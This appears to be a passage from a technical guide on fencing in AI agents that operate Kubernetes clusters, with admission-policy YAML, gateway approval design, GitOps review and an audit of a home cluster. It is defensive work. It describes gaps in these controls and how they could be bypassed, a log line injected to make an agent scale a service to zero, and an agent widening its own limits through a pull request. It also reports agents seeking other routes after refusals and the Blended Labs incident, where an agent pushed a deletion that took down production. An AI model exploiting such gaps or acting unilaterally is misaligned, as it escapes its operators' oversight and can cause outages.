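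The shop can also apply the allow-list to the operator. If the database operator has RoleBindings in the eight application namespaces and no ClusterRoleBinding, a request that names a Secret in agent-gateway fails with a 403 error, no matter who wrote it. Some operators need cluster-wide permissions to run. For those, the shop can withhold the custom resource from the agent and leave database requests to people.

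## Checking the content of each change at admission

The shop's RBAC rules let k8s-server patch checkout, and that permission covers restarting it, changing its container image and switching its service account. Telling these changes apart requires reading the patch, and the built-in way to do that is a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, stable since Kubernetes 1.30. Administrators write the policy's expressions in CEL, the Common Expression Language.

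### The parts of a policy

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes two objects that must both exist before a rule has any effect. The policy contains the rule, and a binding puts it into force. Between them they have four main parts:

- **Match constraints** select requests by kind of object and by operation. The operations are CREATE, UPDATE, DELETE and CONNECT, which covers things like running a command in a Pod. A patch counts as an UPDATE.
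- **Match conditions** are expressions that narrow the selection further, usually by the caller's name.
- **Validations** are expressions that must be true for the request to pass. They can compare the object as it would be after the change with the object as it is now. They can also read the request's details and the Namespace object, and check what else the caller has permission to do.
- **The binding** can limit the policy to certain namespaces, and it sets what happens when a validation is false. Deny refuses the request, Warn sends the caller a warning, and Audit adds a note to the audit log.

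In the staging example, the agent that switched a rule from "deny" to "warn" would have been editing a binding. Deleting the binding would have turned the rule off, but the policy would still have appeared in the list of policies.

An expression can also cause an error, for example by reading a label that an object doesn't have. The policy's failure setting determines whether the error counts as a failed validation (Fail, the default) or the request goes through (Ignore). A boundary should use Fail, because whoever writes an object has some control over whether evaluating it causes an error.

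Under Fail, if a match condition causes an error and no other condition is false, the API server rejects the request, whoever sent it. A mistake in a policy that covers every kind of object could therefore block changes across the whole cluster. But Kubernetes skips the policy if any condition is false, even if others cause errors, so a simple condition that checks whether the caller's name is the agent's protects everyone else. It is also safer to bind a new policy with Audit alone at first and add Deny once the log looks right.

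The API server rejects a policy that contains a syntax error, but a misspelt field name only produces a warning in the policy's status, and the policy stays active. It then rejects every request it evaluates if its `failurePolicy` is `Fail`, or lets them all through if it is `Ignore`.

### A sample policy and the design around it

Podala Narasimha's sample policy applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace. It blocks their changes in that namespace and in the "kube-" namespaces, and it stops them from deleting workloads or scaling them to zero. Its binding uses Deny and Audit, and its failure setting is Fail.

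The most serious gap is in that condition on the caller. In the paper's design, tool servers in another namespace make the changes, so requests reach the API server under a tool server's name. The condition is then false, and the API server skips the whole policy. The paper lists three independent safeguards against the hostile log line containing an instruction to scale checkout to zero. The last is the sample policy, which as printed would let the tool server's request through, so only two safeguards remain.

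The paper's prose is better than its code on this point, because its list of components specifies policy bindings "matched to agent and tool identities". A binding can't select callers, though, so the identity check belongs in the policy's match condition. Impersonation causes a similar problem, because the request then reaches the policy under the person's name instead of the service account's. A team that uses impersonation would have to write the rule for the people being impersonated, which would also restrict them when they work by hand.

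The paper covers some of the other gaps elsewhere:

| What the sample policy misses | What else in the paper covers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers' accounts | The prose asks for a match on them | The printed condition needs changing |
| Objects other than Deployments, StatefulSets and their scale settings | RBAC advice withholds Secrets, service account tokens, commands in Pods, and roles and bindings | ConfigMaps, network policies, DaemonSets and Pods depend on how someone writes the role |
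| The namespaces of the gateway, tool servers and sandboxes | Roles limited to single namespaces give no access there by default | No second check if someone adds a binding there |
| The image, service account and other content of a workload | The gateway checks arguments, people approve changes in production, and a separate admission check verifies image signatures | A swap of one signed image for another, or a change of service account, passes that check |

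The rule against scaling to zero also needs a test, because it could allow such a request. It accepts any object that doesn't specify a number of copies, and the object that represents a scale setting may omit that number when it is zero.

Careful RBAC would make most of these gaps harmless, but in the paper's design each safeguard is meant to hold when the others fail. As future work, the paper proposes disabling the upper layers one at a time and checking that the next layer prevents the harm alone. Trying the log-line attack in such a test, with the gateway's rules switched off, would reveal the mistake in the caller condition.

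### A boundary for the example cluster

The shop's version lists what its agent accounts may change and refuses everything else:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-boundary
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["*"]
      resources: ["*/*"]
  matchConditions:
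  - name: agents-and-tool-servers
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agent-gateway:')
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validations:
  - message: "agent accounts may only update Deployments"
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE' &&
      request.resource.group == 'apps' &&
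      request.resource.resource == 'deployments' &&
      !has(request.subResource)
  - message: "agent accounts may only write in application namespaces"
    expression: >-
      has(request.namespace) && request.namespace in [
      'prod-payments', 'prod-orders', 'prod-catalogue', 'prod-accounts',
      'staging-payments', 'staging-orders', 'staging-catalogue',
      'staging-accounts']
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
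kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-boundary
spec:
  policyName: agent-boundary
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

The condition matches every service account in `agents` and `agent-gateway`, so it will cover any tool server the shop adds there later. Each prefix ends with a colon. Without it, the first prefix would also match accounts in a namespace called `agents-old`. The pattern `*/*` includes subresources such as scale settings, which the first validation refuses. The second validation refuses cluster-scoped objects because requests for them have no namespace.

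If the gateway writes its own objects, this policy will block it until someone adds an exception. For example, some programs use a Lease object to decide which of several copies acts as leader. The audit-only stage should reveal such cases.

The list of namespaces could instead go in a ConfigMap, which a policy can read as a parameter. That would make the list easier for both the platform team and an attacker to change. If the binding doesn't specify which namespace holds the ConfigMap, the API server looks in the namespace of the request, so anyone who can write ConfigMaps in prod-payments can set the rule for that namespace. If the binding allows requests when the parameter is missing, deleting the ConfigMap turns the rule off. The shop keeps the list in the policy because it has only eight names.

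### Allowing a restart and nothing else

The first policy still lets k8s-server put any image in checkout. A second one limits it to the annotation that triggers a restart:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-restart-only
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
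      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: restart-server
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:agent-gateway:k8s-server'
  failurePolicy: Fail
  variables:
  - name: key
    expression: "'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt'"
  - name: before
    expression: "oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  - name: after
    expression: "object.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
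  validations:
  - message: "only the restart annotation may change"
    expression: >-
      variables.after.all(k, k == variables.key ||
      (k in variables.before && variables.before[k] == variables.after[k])) &&
      variables.before.all(k, k == variables.key || k in variables.after)
  - message: "the rest of the Pod template may not change"
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec &&
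      object.spec.template.metadata.?labels ==
      oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?labels &&
      object.spec.template.metadata.?finalizers ==
      oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?finalizers
  - message: "the Deployment's own settings may not change"
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?replicas == oldObject.spec.?replicas &&
      object.spec.selector == oldObject.spec.selector &&
      object.spec.?strategy == oldObject.spec.?strategy &&
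      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused &&
      object.spec.?minReadySeconds == oldObject.spec.?minReadySeconds &&
      object.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit ==
      oldObject.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit &&
      object.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds ==
      oldObject.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds
  - message: "the Deployment's metadata may not change"
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?labels == oldObject.metadata.?labels &&
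      object.metadata.?annotations == oldObject.metadata.?annotations &&
      object.metadata.?finalizers == oldObject.metadata.?finalizers &&
      object.metadata.?ownerReferences == oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences
```

It needs a binding like the first one. The question marks let an expression compare fields that may be missing. The first validation checks that every annotation on the Pod template, except the restart date, is the same before and after the patch. The others compare the rest of the Deployment piece by piece, leaving out bookkeeping fields, such as the generation number, that the API server updates itself.

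Because k8s-server can no longer change a Deployment's service account or program, it also can't reach the shop's admission policies by the kind of route it once used. The shop still keeps powerful accounts out of its application namespaces, because this protection disappears if someone deletes the policy or its binding.

The policy may not block every other change, because CEL can't easily express "everything except this field" and the policy instead lists what must stay the same. It compares the Pod's specification as a whole, so it covers any field that Kubernetes later adds there. A new field directly under the Deployment's `spec` would go unchecked until someone added it to the list, so the team should reread the policy at every upgrade. According to the Kubernetes documentation, equality also ignores the order of items in some lists, so a patch that only reordered such a list might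 pass. The policy could also refuse an ordinary restart if a mutating webhook edits Deployments, because admission policies run after those webhooks. Before relying on the policy, the team should test a restart, an image change and a service account change on its own version of Kubernetes.

The shop's agent also adjusts memory limits, which this policy blocks. The shop moves that task to another tool server, which uses an account called k8s-memory and needs a different rule. In CEL, that rule would have to compare every field of a container except its resources, more than twenty in all.

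### When a webhook is the better choice

A webhook could check the memory change more simply. It is an ordinary program, so it can copy the old and new versions of the Deployment, remove the memory limits from each and compare what is left. It would then reject changes to any field that Kubernetes adds later, without anyone editing the rule.

A policy can use only the current request, the object it affects, the namespace and perhaps a parameter. A webhook can also look up other objects, check with the gateway whether a person approved this exact change, or count an account's restarts in the past hour. A policy keeps no record of earlier requests, but the restart annotation contains the time of the last restart, so an extra validation could require the new time to be at least ten minutes after the old one. That would slow an agent caught in a restart loop, because the tool server's fixed code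 writes the time, but an attacker who controlled the tool server could write any time.

A webhook has to be running and reachable to check a change. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, an enhancement proposal about admission control, suggests repairing an unreachable webhook or changing its failure setting. But changing the setting to Ignore would lift the webhook's limit during an outage, when people may well be asking the agent for help. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy doesn't depend on a separate program, because the API server evaluates it.

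The shop therefore uses policies for the boundary and for restarts, and a webhook set to Fail for memory limits. The webhook has its own match condition, so the API server calls it only for k8s-memory's requests. If the webhook stops, the agent can't change memory limits, but restarts still work and other users' requests aren't affected.

### Deriving the permitted content automatically

Listing the permitted fields by hand is slow and error-prone. *KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) generates the list from an application's Helm chart, a package of templates and default values that the Helm tool turns into Kubernetes objects. The chart shows which fields the application uses, so a request that uses any other field is suspect.

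KubeFence first replaces the default values with types, so a replica count of 1 becomes "any integer". It keeps every option where the chart offers a fixed set, and locks security-sensitive fields to safe values. It then renders the templates several times, so that each option appears at least once, and merges the results into one schema for each kind of object. A proxy in front of the API server checks every request from outside against this schema and blocks any that don't fit. The API server accepts connections only from the proxy, so clients can't bypass it.

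The researchers tested KubeFence on Kubernetes 1.28.6 with the charts for Nginx, MLflow, PostgreSQL, RabbitMQ and SonarQube. They inserted 15 dangerous settings into each application's legitimate files, eight linked to known vulnerabilities and seven that are common misconfigurations. For comparison, they gave each application the narrowest RBAC role that a tool could derive from its normal activity. RBAC blocked none of the 75 resulting requests, while KubeFence blocked all of them without blocking the applications' legitimate requests.

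They also counted how many of the API's 4,882 configurable fields each method could block. RBAC blocked between 21 and 80 percent, depending on the application, and KubeFence blocked between 96 and 99 percent. The difference averaged 35 percentage points across the five applications. Deploying an application through the proxy took 27 to 85 milliseconds longer, an increase of 13 to 27 percent. The proxy used about 86 MiB of memory.

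The zero for RBAC was inevitable because RBAC never reads the fields in question. A comparison with admission control would have been more informative, since the built-in Pod security standards already forbid several of the dangerous settings, including privileged containers and use of the node's own network. The results do show that a chart can supply a workable list of permitted content, at least for the five applications tested.

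KubeFence checks whether a request's content is ever acceptable for that application, but it doesn't compare the request with what is stored, so it solves a different problem from the restart rule. If the schema allows any integer for the number of copies, it allows a change from ten to zero. The proxy is also one more component to protect, and it has to be working whenever engineers need the API server. Cesarano and Natella suggest building the check into the API server to save time, which would also remove the dependency on the proxy. A team could get part of the benefit now by using the generated schema as a draft for its own admission policies.

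### Who protects the policies

The agent-boundary policy doesn't protect itself, although it seems to match every kind of object. Kubernetes doesn't apply policies and webhooks created through the API to six kinds of admission configuration object: validating and mutating admission policies, the bindings for each, and the configurations of validating and mutating webhooks. If k8s-server tried to delete the binding for agent-boundary, only RBAC could block the request.

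RBAC therefore has to withhold write access to these six kinds, including permission to create them, from every account in the agent's effective reach. In the shop, only Argo CD, the account that installs policies, and the administrators keep that access. A new validating policy can't loosen an existing one, because a request has to pass them all, but it can block people's work. A new mutating policy can rewrite objects before they are stored.

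Some requests for information are exempt too. They include token reviews, which check whether a token is valid, and access reviews, which check whether an account may do something. According to Kubernetes, an admission rule that blocked them could lock a cluster out of its own authentication. The exemption is harmless here because these requests store nothing. It also lets the shop's gateway still have agents' tokens reviewed despite the wildcards in agent-boundary. Policies already skip these requests, and the proposal extends the exemption to webhooks by default from version 1.37.

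Policies loaded from files can protect the six kinds of admission object. Sharma and colleagues announced that this feature moved from alpha to beta in version 1.37. Under the proposal's criteria for beta, the feature is on by default, but it does nothing until an administrator gives the API server a directory of policy files. The developers also considered adding deny rules to RBAC, but decided against it because it would require a major redesign and wouldn't help a new cluster before anyone has created its policies.

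The Kubernetes documentation includes an example of a file-based policy that rejects any change to admission objects with a certain label. It checks the label on the stored object, so nobody can remove the label and then edit the object. But it also applies to administrators. If a labelled policy blocked essential writes, administrators would have to change the policy file on every control plane machine before they could delete the labelled policy through the API.

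The shop could meet its needs by loading agent-boundary and its binding from a file. The policy already refuses everything except updates to Deployments, and loading it from a file would extend that refusal to changes to admission objects. It would restrict only the agent and gateway accounts, so administrators could still repair a faulty policy. The names of the policy and binding would have to end in `.static.k8s.io`. The list of namespaces would have to stay in the policy because file-based policies can't read parameters.

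The API server won't start if one of these files is invalid, but if a later edit is faulty, it keeps using the previous version. Each API server reads its own copy of the files, so the copies need to be kept the same. Each server also exposes a hash of its loaded files as a metric, which makes differences easy to spot.

A team also needs access to the API server's startup options and to the machines it runs on, which customers of a managed Kubernetes service usually don't have. Anyone who can write to those machines can change the policies, so the agent must not be able to write to them, for example through a privileged Pod on a control plane node.

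## Sending changes through a gateway, a reviewer or a controller

An agent that can't write to the cluster can still cause a change by asking a person or another program to make it. It can call a tool server behind a gateway, open a pull request for a person to merge, or send a controller one of the few kinds of request it accepts. A defender therefore needs to know which person or program has permission to write, and how far the agent can influence them.

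### From alert to approved restart

In Podala Narasimha's restart of checkout, the first safeguard comes before the tool call. The design splits the agent into a reader and a planner. The reader fetches logs and metrics with read-only tools and passes the planner a summary marked as quoted data. The planner proposes the restart without seeing the raw logs, so an instruction hidden in a log line can affect the plan only if the summary includes it.

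The planner's call then goes to the gateway's policy engine. The engine needs the arguments as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can scale a service to ten copies or to zero. The paper's sample policy allows reads in the agent's own namespaces and pull requests to approved repositories. It holds disruptive calls in production for approval and refuses any call that scales a service to zero.

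The paper's plan lets agents make changes in staging as long as they notify someone, but the sample policy has no rule that permits a restart there, so the gateway would refuse it. Refusing a permitted restart is safer than allowing a forbidden one, but a team that copied the policy would have an agent that could perform restarts in production with approval but couldn't perform any in staging.

Before approving a held call, the engineer sees who asked for it, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool and its arguments, and the approval expires after a time. If the engineer approves a restart of `checkout` and the agent then asks to restart `orders`, the hash is different and the gateway holds the new call.

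The paper says this stops anyone from reusing an approval for a different action, but it doesn't say that an approval works only once. An agent caught in a restart loop sends the same call with the same hash each time, so the gateway should cancel an approval after one use. The hash covers the text of the arguments, not what they refer to, so a call to merge pull request 212 has the same hash before and after someone adds a commit to the pull request. Tools like that should take an argument that fixes the content, such as a commit identifier or an image digest.

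After approval, the gateway forwards the call to the tool server, which must refuse calls from any other client. Otherwise an agent with a network route to the tool server could skip the approval.

This arrangement takes credentials away from the agent and collects them in one place. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says a credential proxy "concentrates" an agent's authority rather than removing it. He warns against proxies that attach a credential to any request the agent makes, and against one shared credential that makes every agent look identical in the logs. In the shop, anyone who can edit the gateway's policy or its list of approvers can do anything the tool servers can do.

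### Whether the gateway should be the only check

Some designers would put every rule in the gateway. Rules there can check who made the request, what the task is and whether anyone approved the call, while the API server receives only a patch from k8s-server. One set of rules is also easier to review than two. Podala Narasimha partly agrees, listing drift between the design's many policies as a remaining risk.

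Someone with a tool server's leaked token can bypass the gateway, and an error in the gateway's policy can let a harmful call through. The API server still applies RBAC and admission rules in both cases, which is why Podala Narasimha repeats some of the gateway's limits there. The gateway can refuse a call earlier and with more context than the API server has.

The reply is convincing for limits that never depend on the task, such as a ban on writing to agent-gateway, but not for the approval itself. The API server will accept a restart from k8s-server whether or not an engineer approved it, unless the team adds a webhook that looks up the approval. Calls that a tool server makes to a cloud provider or a Git host don't pass through the API server, so the fallback for those has to be the cloud role or the repository's own rules.

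The shop therefore splits the rules between the gateway and the API server. The gateway controls who may request what, when a person must approve, and how often the agent may act. The API server enforces the namespace list and restricts which fields may change. Only the namespace list appears in both, and a test can compare the two copies.

### A pull request instead of a write

With GitOps, the agent opens a pull request instead of making the tool call. Automated checks examine the files before a person reviews them. After the merge, the agent can watch the rollout through k8s-reader.

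The reviewer sees the proposed files before they take effect, and Git keeps a record that makes the change easy to reverse. Podala Narasimha wants agents to be able to propose every change they could otherwise make directly, so that most repairs go through review. The gateway can pass these proposals without asking for approval, because a person later decides whether to merge them.

Pull requests work better for lasting changes, such as a new memory limit, than for restarts. Restarting the checkout service through a pull request would leave a timestamp in the repository that nobody needs, and the service would keep failing until a reviewer was free. A new memory limit has to go in the repository anyway, because Argo CD may otherwise report the difference between the repository and the cluster as drift.

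The authority now belongs to whoever can merge, whoever can change the repository's settings, and the controller. Admission rules written for the agent's accounts don't cover merged changes, because these reach the API server under Argo CD's name. For example, the shop's agent-restart-only policy checks requests from k8s-server, so a merged pull request can change checkout's image or service account, which k8s-server can't do.

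### When the repository also holds the agent's limits

Suppose the shop keeps everything in one repository, with applications in one folder and the gateway, roles and admission policies in another. The agent opens a pull request to fix the catalogue service. The request changes fourteen files, including one where it adds a namespace to the list in agent-boundary. If the reviewer misses that line, Argo CD applies it with administrator's rights, and the agent has widened its own limits without needing any permissions in the cluster.

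Four remedies help, and each leaves something for the others to cover:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories, with the agent's token valid only for the applications | Pull requests that touch the files of protected components | Application files that create objects in protected namespaces |
| Required owners for protected paths, if one repository holds everything | Merges there without the platform team's approval | Shared templates outside those paths, and the owners file itself unless it has an owner |
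| A token that can't merge | The agent approving its own work | A reviewer who is careless or in a hurry |
| A limited controller project | Forbidden kinds of object, or objects in forbidden namespaces, whatever somebody merged | Changes to the project's own definition, if the agent's pull requests can reach it |

A file's folder doesn't determine where its object will go. A manifest among the catalogue's files can name agent-gateway as its namespace, or define a ClusterRoleBinding. An Argo CD project can block such changes by listing the repositories, namespaces and kinds of object that its applications may use. The shop's project for applications covers the eight application namespaces and leaves out Roles, RoleBindings and NetworkPolicies, because some of those limit the agent within these namespaces. Argo CD can also apply a project's changes under a service account with fewer permissions,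 so that the API server enforces the same limits.

Thakker would separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. His policy for a coding agent lets it commit to its own branch and open a pull request, but not merge, force-push or push to protected branches. He would have the version control system enforce these restrictions, so they hold even if the agent bypasses its own command policy. On GitHub, permission to push branches to a repository also permits merging unless a branch rule prevents it, so choosing the right token is not enough. An agent that works from its own fork, a separate copy of the repository, needs no write access to the original.

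The automated checks process files the agent wrote and sometimes run code from them, so the agent may be able to use any credential the checks have. The checks should therefore have no cluster credential and no token that can merge changes.

### The Blended Labs outage

Blended Labs, a small team, lost its production environment because its GitOps setup had no review step for its coding agent. According to the team's *How I took down prod*, an engineer was working with the agent on 29 June 2026 to find out why a service kept failing to deploy. The agent noticed two blocks of configuration in different files that seemed to define the same thing. It said it would remove one and pushed the commit before the engineer could press Escape.

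The block was the root configuration for Flux, the team's GitOps controller, and listed everything else Flux should install. The engineer told the agent not to delete it, but Flux had already read the commit. The team had set Flux to delete anything from the cluster that was no longer in Git, so Flux deleted its own root configuration. When the engineer listed the services Flux managed, only one of about a dozen was left.

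In the commit log, the deletion is at 12:15 and the commit that restored the files is at 12:19. Flux still couldn't read the files because the configuration that pointed it to them was gone, so the engineer also had to apply that configuration directly to the cluster. Production came back about 90 seconds later. Recovery took roughly 11 minutes from detection.

Blended Labs rightly credits GitOps for the quick recovery, because Git showed exactly what the cluster should contain. But GitOps also spread the mistake within minutes. No merge rule stopped the agent from pushing straight to the branch that Flux followed, so the engineer's only safeguard was to notice and object in time.

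A reviewer might not have caught the error either, because the commit's title made it sound like routine tidying: it described the removal of a duplicate and an unrelated timeout. This engineer would probably have recognised the danger, though, having once made the same mistake by hand. A setting that stops Flux from pruning its root configuration would have protected the team without relying on anyone's memory. Recovery also required someone who could write to the cluster without Flux, so a team that replaces all direct access with GitOps still needs an emergency credential.

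### An agent that only reads

The cautious choice is to have the agent propose changes and a person make them. CNCF published a walkthrough of such an agent running in the cluster with a small local model, Mistral 7B. When asked about a namespace, it reads the state of the Pods, the last ten events, and the last 20 lines of logs from any Pod that isn't running. It then explains the fault and suggests a command. Its ClusterRole allows only the verbs get and list, and the walkthrough advises adding other verbs one at a time, each with its own rule and review.

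A person has to act before anything in the cluster changes, but an engineer may run a bad command on the agent's advice. The article therefore overstates the case when it says it is acceptable for the agent to be wrong because "being wrong has no consequences". The role also lets the agent read logs and ConfigMaps in every namespace.

Even this agent's setup lets one program commit changes that nobody reviews. The agent's prompts, choice of model and RBAC rules live in Git, and a program called Argo CD Image Updater checks an image registry every two minutes. When it finds a new image with a suitable tag, it commits the tag to the main branch and Argo CD deploys the image. Anyone who can publish an image under that name can therefore replace the agent's program without a pull request. The updater's Git token also needs protection, because it can commit to main and so may be able to change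 the agent's role as well as an image tag. The read-only agent can't fetch the token itself because it has no access to Secrets. Keeping the role in a repository where the updater can't write would prevent the token from being used to change it.

### What approvals cost

Gateway approvals and pull requests depend on someone reading each request properly, but people who see many requests read them less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines, and changes waited about 3.5 times as long for review. The paper attributes the slower, less thorough reviewing to habit under a growing workload.

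Habituation is a plausible explanation for the higher approval rate of agents' pull requests. The paper gives some evidence that the rate didn't rise simply because the agents improved. It rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, and approval of human authors' pull requests fell in the same repositories over the same period. The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same. However, a higher approval rate doesn't by itself show that more faults got through.

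People also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the prompt what they were approving. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever that script contains. Some reports had both problems. The paper examined only reports of trouble, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval works well.

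Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. A gateway should therefore stop the agent and call a person after several refusals in a row, as Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker does.

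Experienced users may supervise differently rather than less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting works if there is time to stop a change before it does harm, and there wasn't at Blended Labs.

None of this evidence comes from on-call engineers approving changes to a cluster. They may take more care because production is at stake, or less because they are working in the middle of the night. Podala Narasimha proposes recording the number of approvals in each incident and how long each one takes. Until those data exist, a team has to estimate the delay from its own on-call records. If an engineer usually takes ten minutes to answer an alert, waiting for approval adds about ten minutes to an outage that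 a restart would have fixed.

The shop keeps the number of approvals low by letting the agent restart staging services with only a notification. In production, an engineer approves each restart. If nobody answers, the request expires and the gateway calls the next person, because letting requests through after a timeout would leave the cluster unprotected at night. The prompt shows the change and whether it can be undone, an idea from *Let the Agent Do It?*. If engineers approve the same restart every week without hesitation, the platform team can write a rule that permits it a limited number of times in a given period. That rule goes through review once, whereas an "always allow" button would let one tired engineer make the same decision alone.

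### Requests to a controller

A controller can take over decisions that don't need a person's judgment. The agent creates an object describing the change it wants, and the controller checks the request against fixed rules and makes the change with its own permissions. OpenClaw.rocks' *OpenClaw Kubernetes Operator* uses this method to let an agent change its own configuration. The operator runs OpenClaw agents and describes each one in an OpenClawInstance object.

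The feature is off by default. An administrator who turns it on chooses which of four actions to permit. These cover skills (packages that add abilities), configuration, environment variables and workspace files. To request a change, the agent creates an OpenClawSelfConfig object that names an instance and the change. The operator checks the request against the permitted actions, refuses to overwrite protected configuration keys, and marks the request as applied, denied or failed. It deletes finished requests after an hour, so a team that wants a lasting record needs the API server's audit log.

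An agent with this feature can't edit its own workload or role directly. But each of the four actions may still widen what it can do:

| Permitted action | How it could widen the agent's authority | A safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | New code, from a public registry or GitHub, runs with the agent's credentials | People install skills, at fixed versions |
| Configuration | Settings for tools, sandboxing or the gateway may change unless a protected key covers each one | A short list of harmless keys, with everything else refused |
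| Environment variables | A variable can override other settings; the operator prefers a gateway token set this way to the one it generated | Leave the action off |
| Workspace files | The agent can rewrite the instructions it reads in later sessions | Allow notes, and compare instruction files with Git |

The operator stops skill packages from running scripts while it installs them, but the agent may run their code afterwards. Leaving workspace files off the list doesn't fully protect the agent's instructions either. The operator copies these files to a writable volume at first start and never overwrites them, so the agent's edits survive restarts.

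Turning the feature on also gives the agent's Pod an API token and a network route to the API server, which the operator withholds by default. The token only lets the agent read its own instance and create requests. But if someone later binds more permissions to the token's service account, the agent can use them without going through a gateway.

RBAC can't limit which instance a request names. If two agents share a namespace, one might be able to reconfigure the other unless the operator checks who sent the request, so giving each agent its own namespace is safer.

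The feature can also override reviewed configuration. If Argo CD or Flux manages the main configuration field and the agent changes it through a request, the operator takes over ownership of the whole field, and the configuration a reviewer sees in Git may no longer be in force. A team that manages this field through Git should leave configuration off the list of permitted actions.

Lists of protected keys tend to fall behind the software. OpenClaw has a tool that lets a model change the gateway's configuration, separate from the operator's requests. In April, GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reported that the tool's guard didn't cover the sandbox policy, plugins, gateway authentication or tool server settings, among others. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published in May, attributes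 such gaps to developers maintaining the list of protected settings by hand while the configuration grew faster than the list. Since version 2026.4.23, the tool has permitted changes to a few prompt and model settings and to rules about when the agent responds to a mention, and rejected everything else. The operator's list of protected keys may become outdated in the same way, so a team should reread it at every upgrade.

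### Keeping the model out of the write path

Another operator, Prismer-AI's *k8s4claw*, is meant to provide stronger protection by keeping the language model "out of the cluster's write path". According to the project's own description, the agent's service account can't patch workloads. The model can only submit an "ops-intent" annotation on a Claw, the object that describes an agent, and a controller written in Go handles the request.

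Withholding workload permissions is sound, but RBAC can't restrict a patch to one annotation, so an account that can patch the Claw can also change the rest of it. willamhou's introduction to *k8s4claw* shows that a Claw's settings include the agent's runtime and the Secret that supplies its credentials. The operator builds the agent's workload from those settings, so permission to patch a Claw can amount to permission to change the workload.

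The update controller that willamhou describes records its progress in other annotations on the Claw, including the image it is about to install. An admission rule should therefore let the agent's account change only the ops-intent annotation, much as the shop's restart rule limits changes to Deployments. If k8s4claw's own webhooks perform this check, the team has to keep them running. The developer's instructions for trying the operator on a laptop include turning the webhooks off, but willamhou says to leave them on in a cluster.

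A separate request object is easier to protect than an annotation because the agent needs permission only to create requests, not to edit the object they affect. The shop could define a RestartRequest with a single field, the name of a Deployment, and write a controller that accepts eight known names and restarts each at most once every ten minutes. The API server would record each request under the agent's own name, and restarts would still work while the gateway was down. However, the agent would need an API token, and the shop would have another privileged program to protect. The shop does not write the controller, since k8s-server already does the same job behind the gateway.

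## Auditing, testing and recovering the boundary

A team can do part of an audit on paper by comparing each permission's purpose with what it allows. One home cluster administered by AI agents is good for practising this because its owner has published both. Its Kubernetes security page, last reviewed on 21 March 2026, gives a purpose for each of the agents' permissions, though the owner may have changed the set-up since. A companion page, *OpenClaw*, has the same title as the page discussed earlier about a different home cluster.

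Six agents run in the same Pod as their gateway, on the cluster they administer. Argo CD deploys that Pod and the cluster's other applications from Git.

The owner got several difficult things right. The agents don't have the cluster-admin role, and they can't create workloads or write to roles, bindings or network policies. Lasting changes go through pull requests, which need an approving review before merging. The agents' GitHub token works for only one repository and can't change its settings, and each commit carries the name of the agent that made it. The owner also lists ten remaining risks, including that a misbehaving agent could restart or scale down any Deployment.

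### Stated purpose and actual permission

The agents' service account can patch several kinds of object in every namespace, including those of the gateway and Argo CD. The owner describes a narrow purpose for each permission, but the permissions aren't limited to those purposes. For example, the account can patch any ExternalSecret, which specifies what a controller copies from a secret manager into a Kubernetes Secret.

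| Cluster-wide permission | Stated purpose | What else it allows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Deployments and StatefulSets | Restart or roll back a workload | Changing any workload's program, service account or mounted Secrets | Roles in the application namespaces only, plus a restart-only admission rule |
| Patch their scale settings | Emergency scaling | Scaling the gateway or Argo CD to zero | The same Roles, plus an admission rule that sets a minimum |
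| Patch ConfigMaps, Services and storage claims | Annotations for troubleshooting | Changing the settings of Argo CD, the gateway or cluster DNS | Remove the permission |
| Patch ExternalSecrets | Fetching a credential again at once | Changing which credential the controller copies | An admission rule that permits only the annotation that triggers a fetch |
| Patch Argo CD Applications | Refreshing an application | Changing its repository, destination or sync settings | An admission rule that permits only the refresh annotation |

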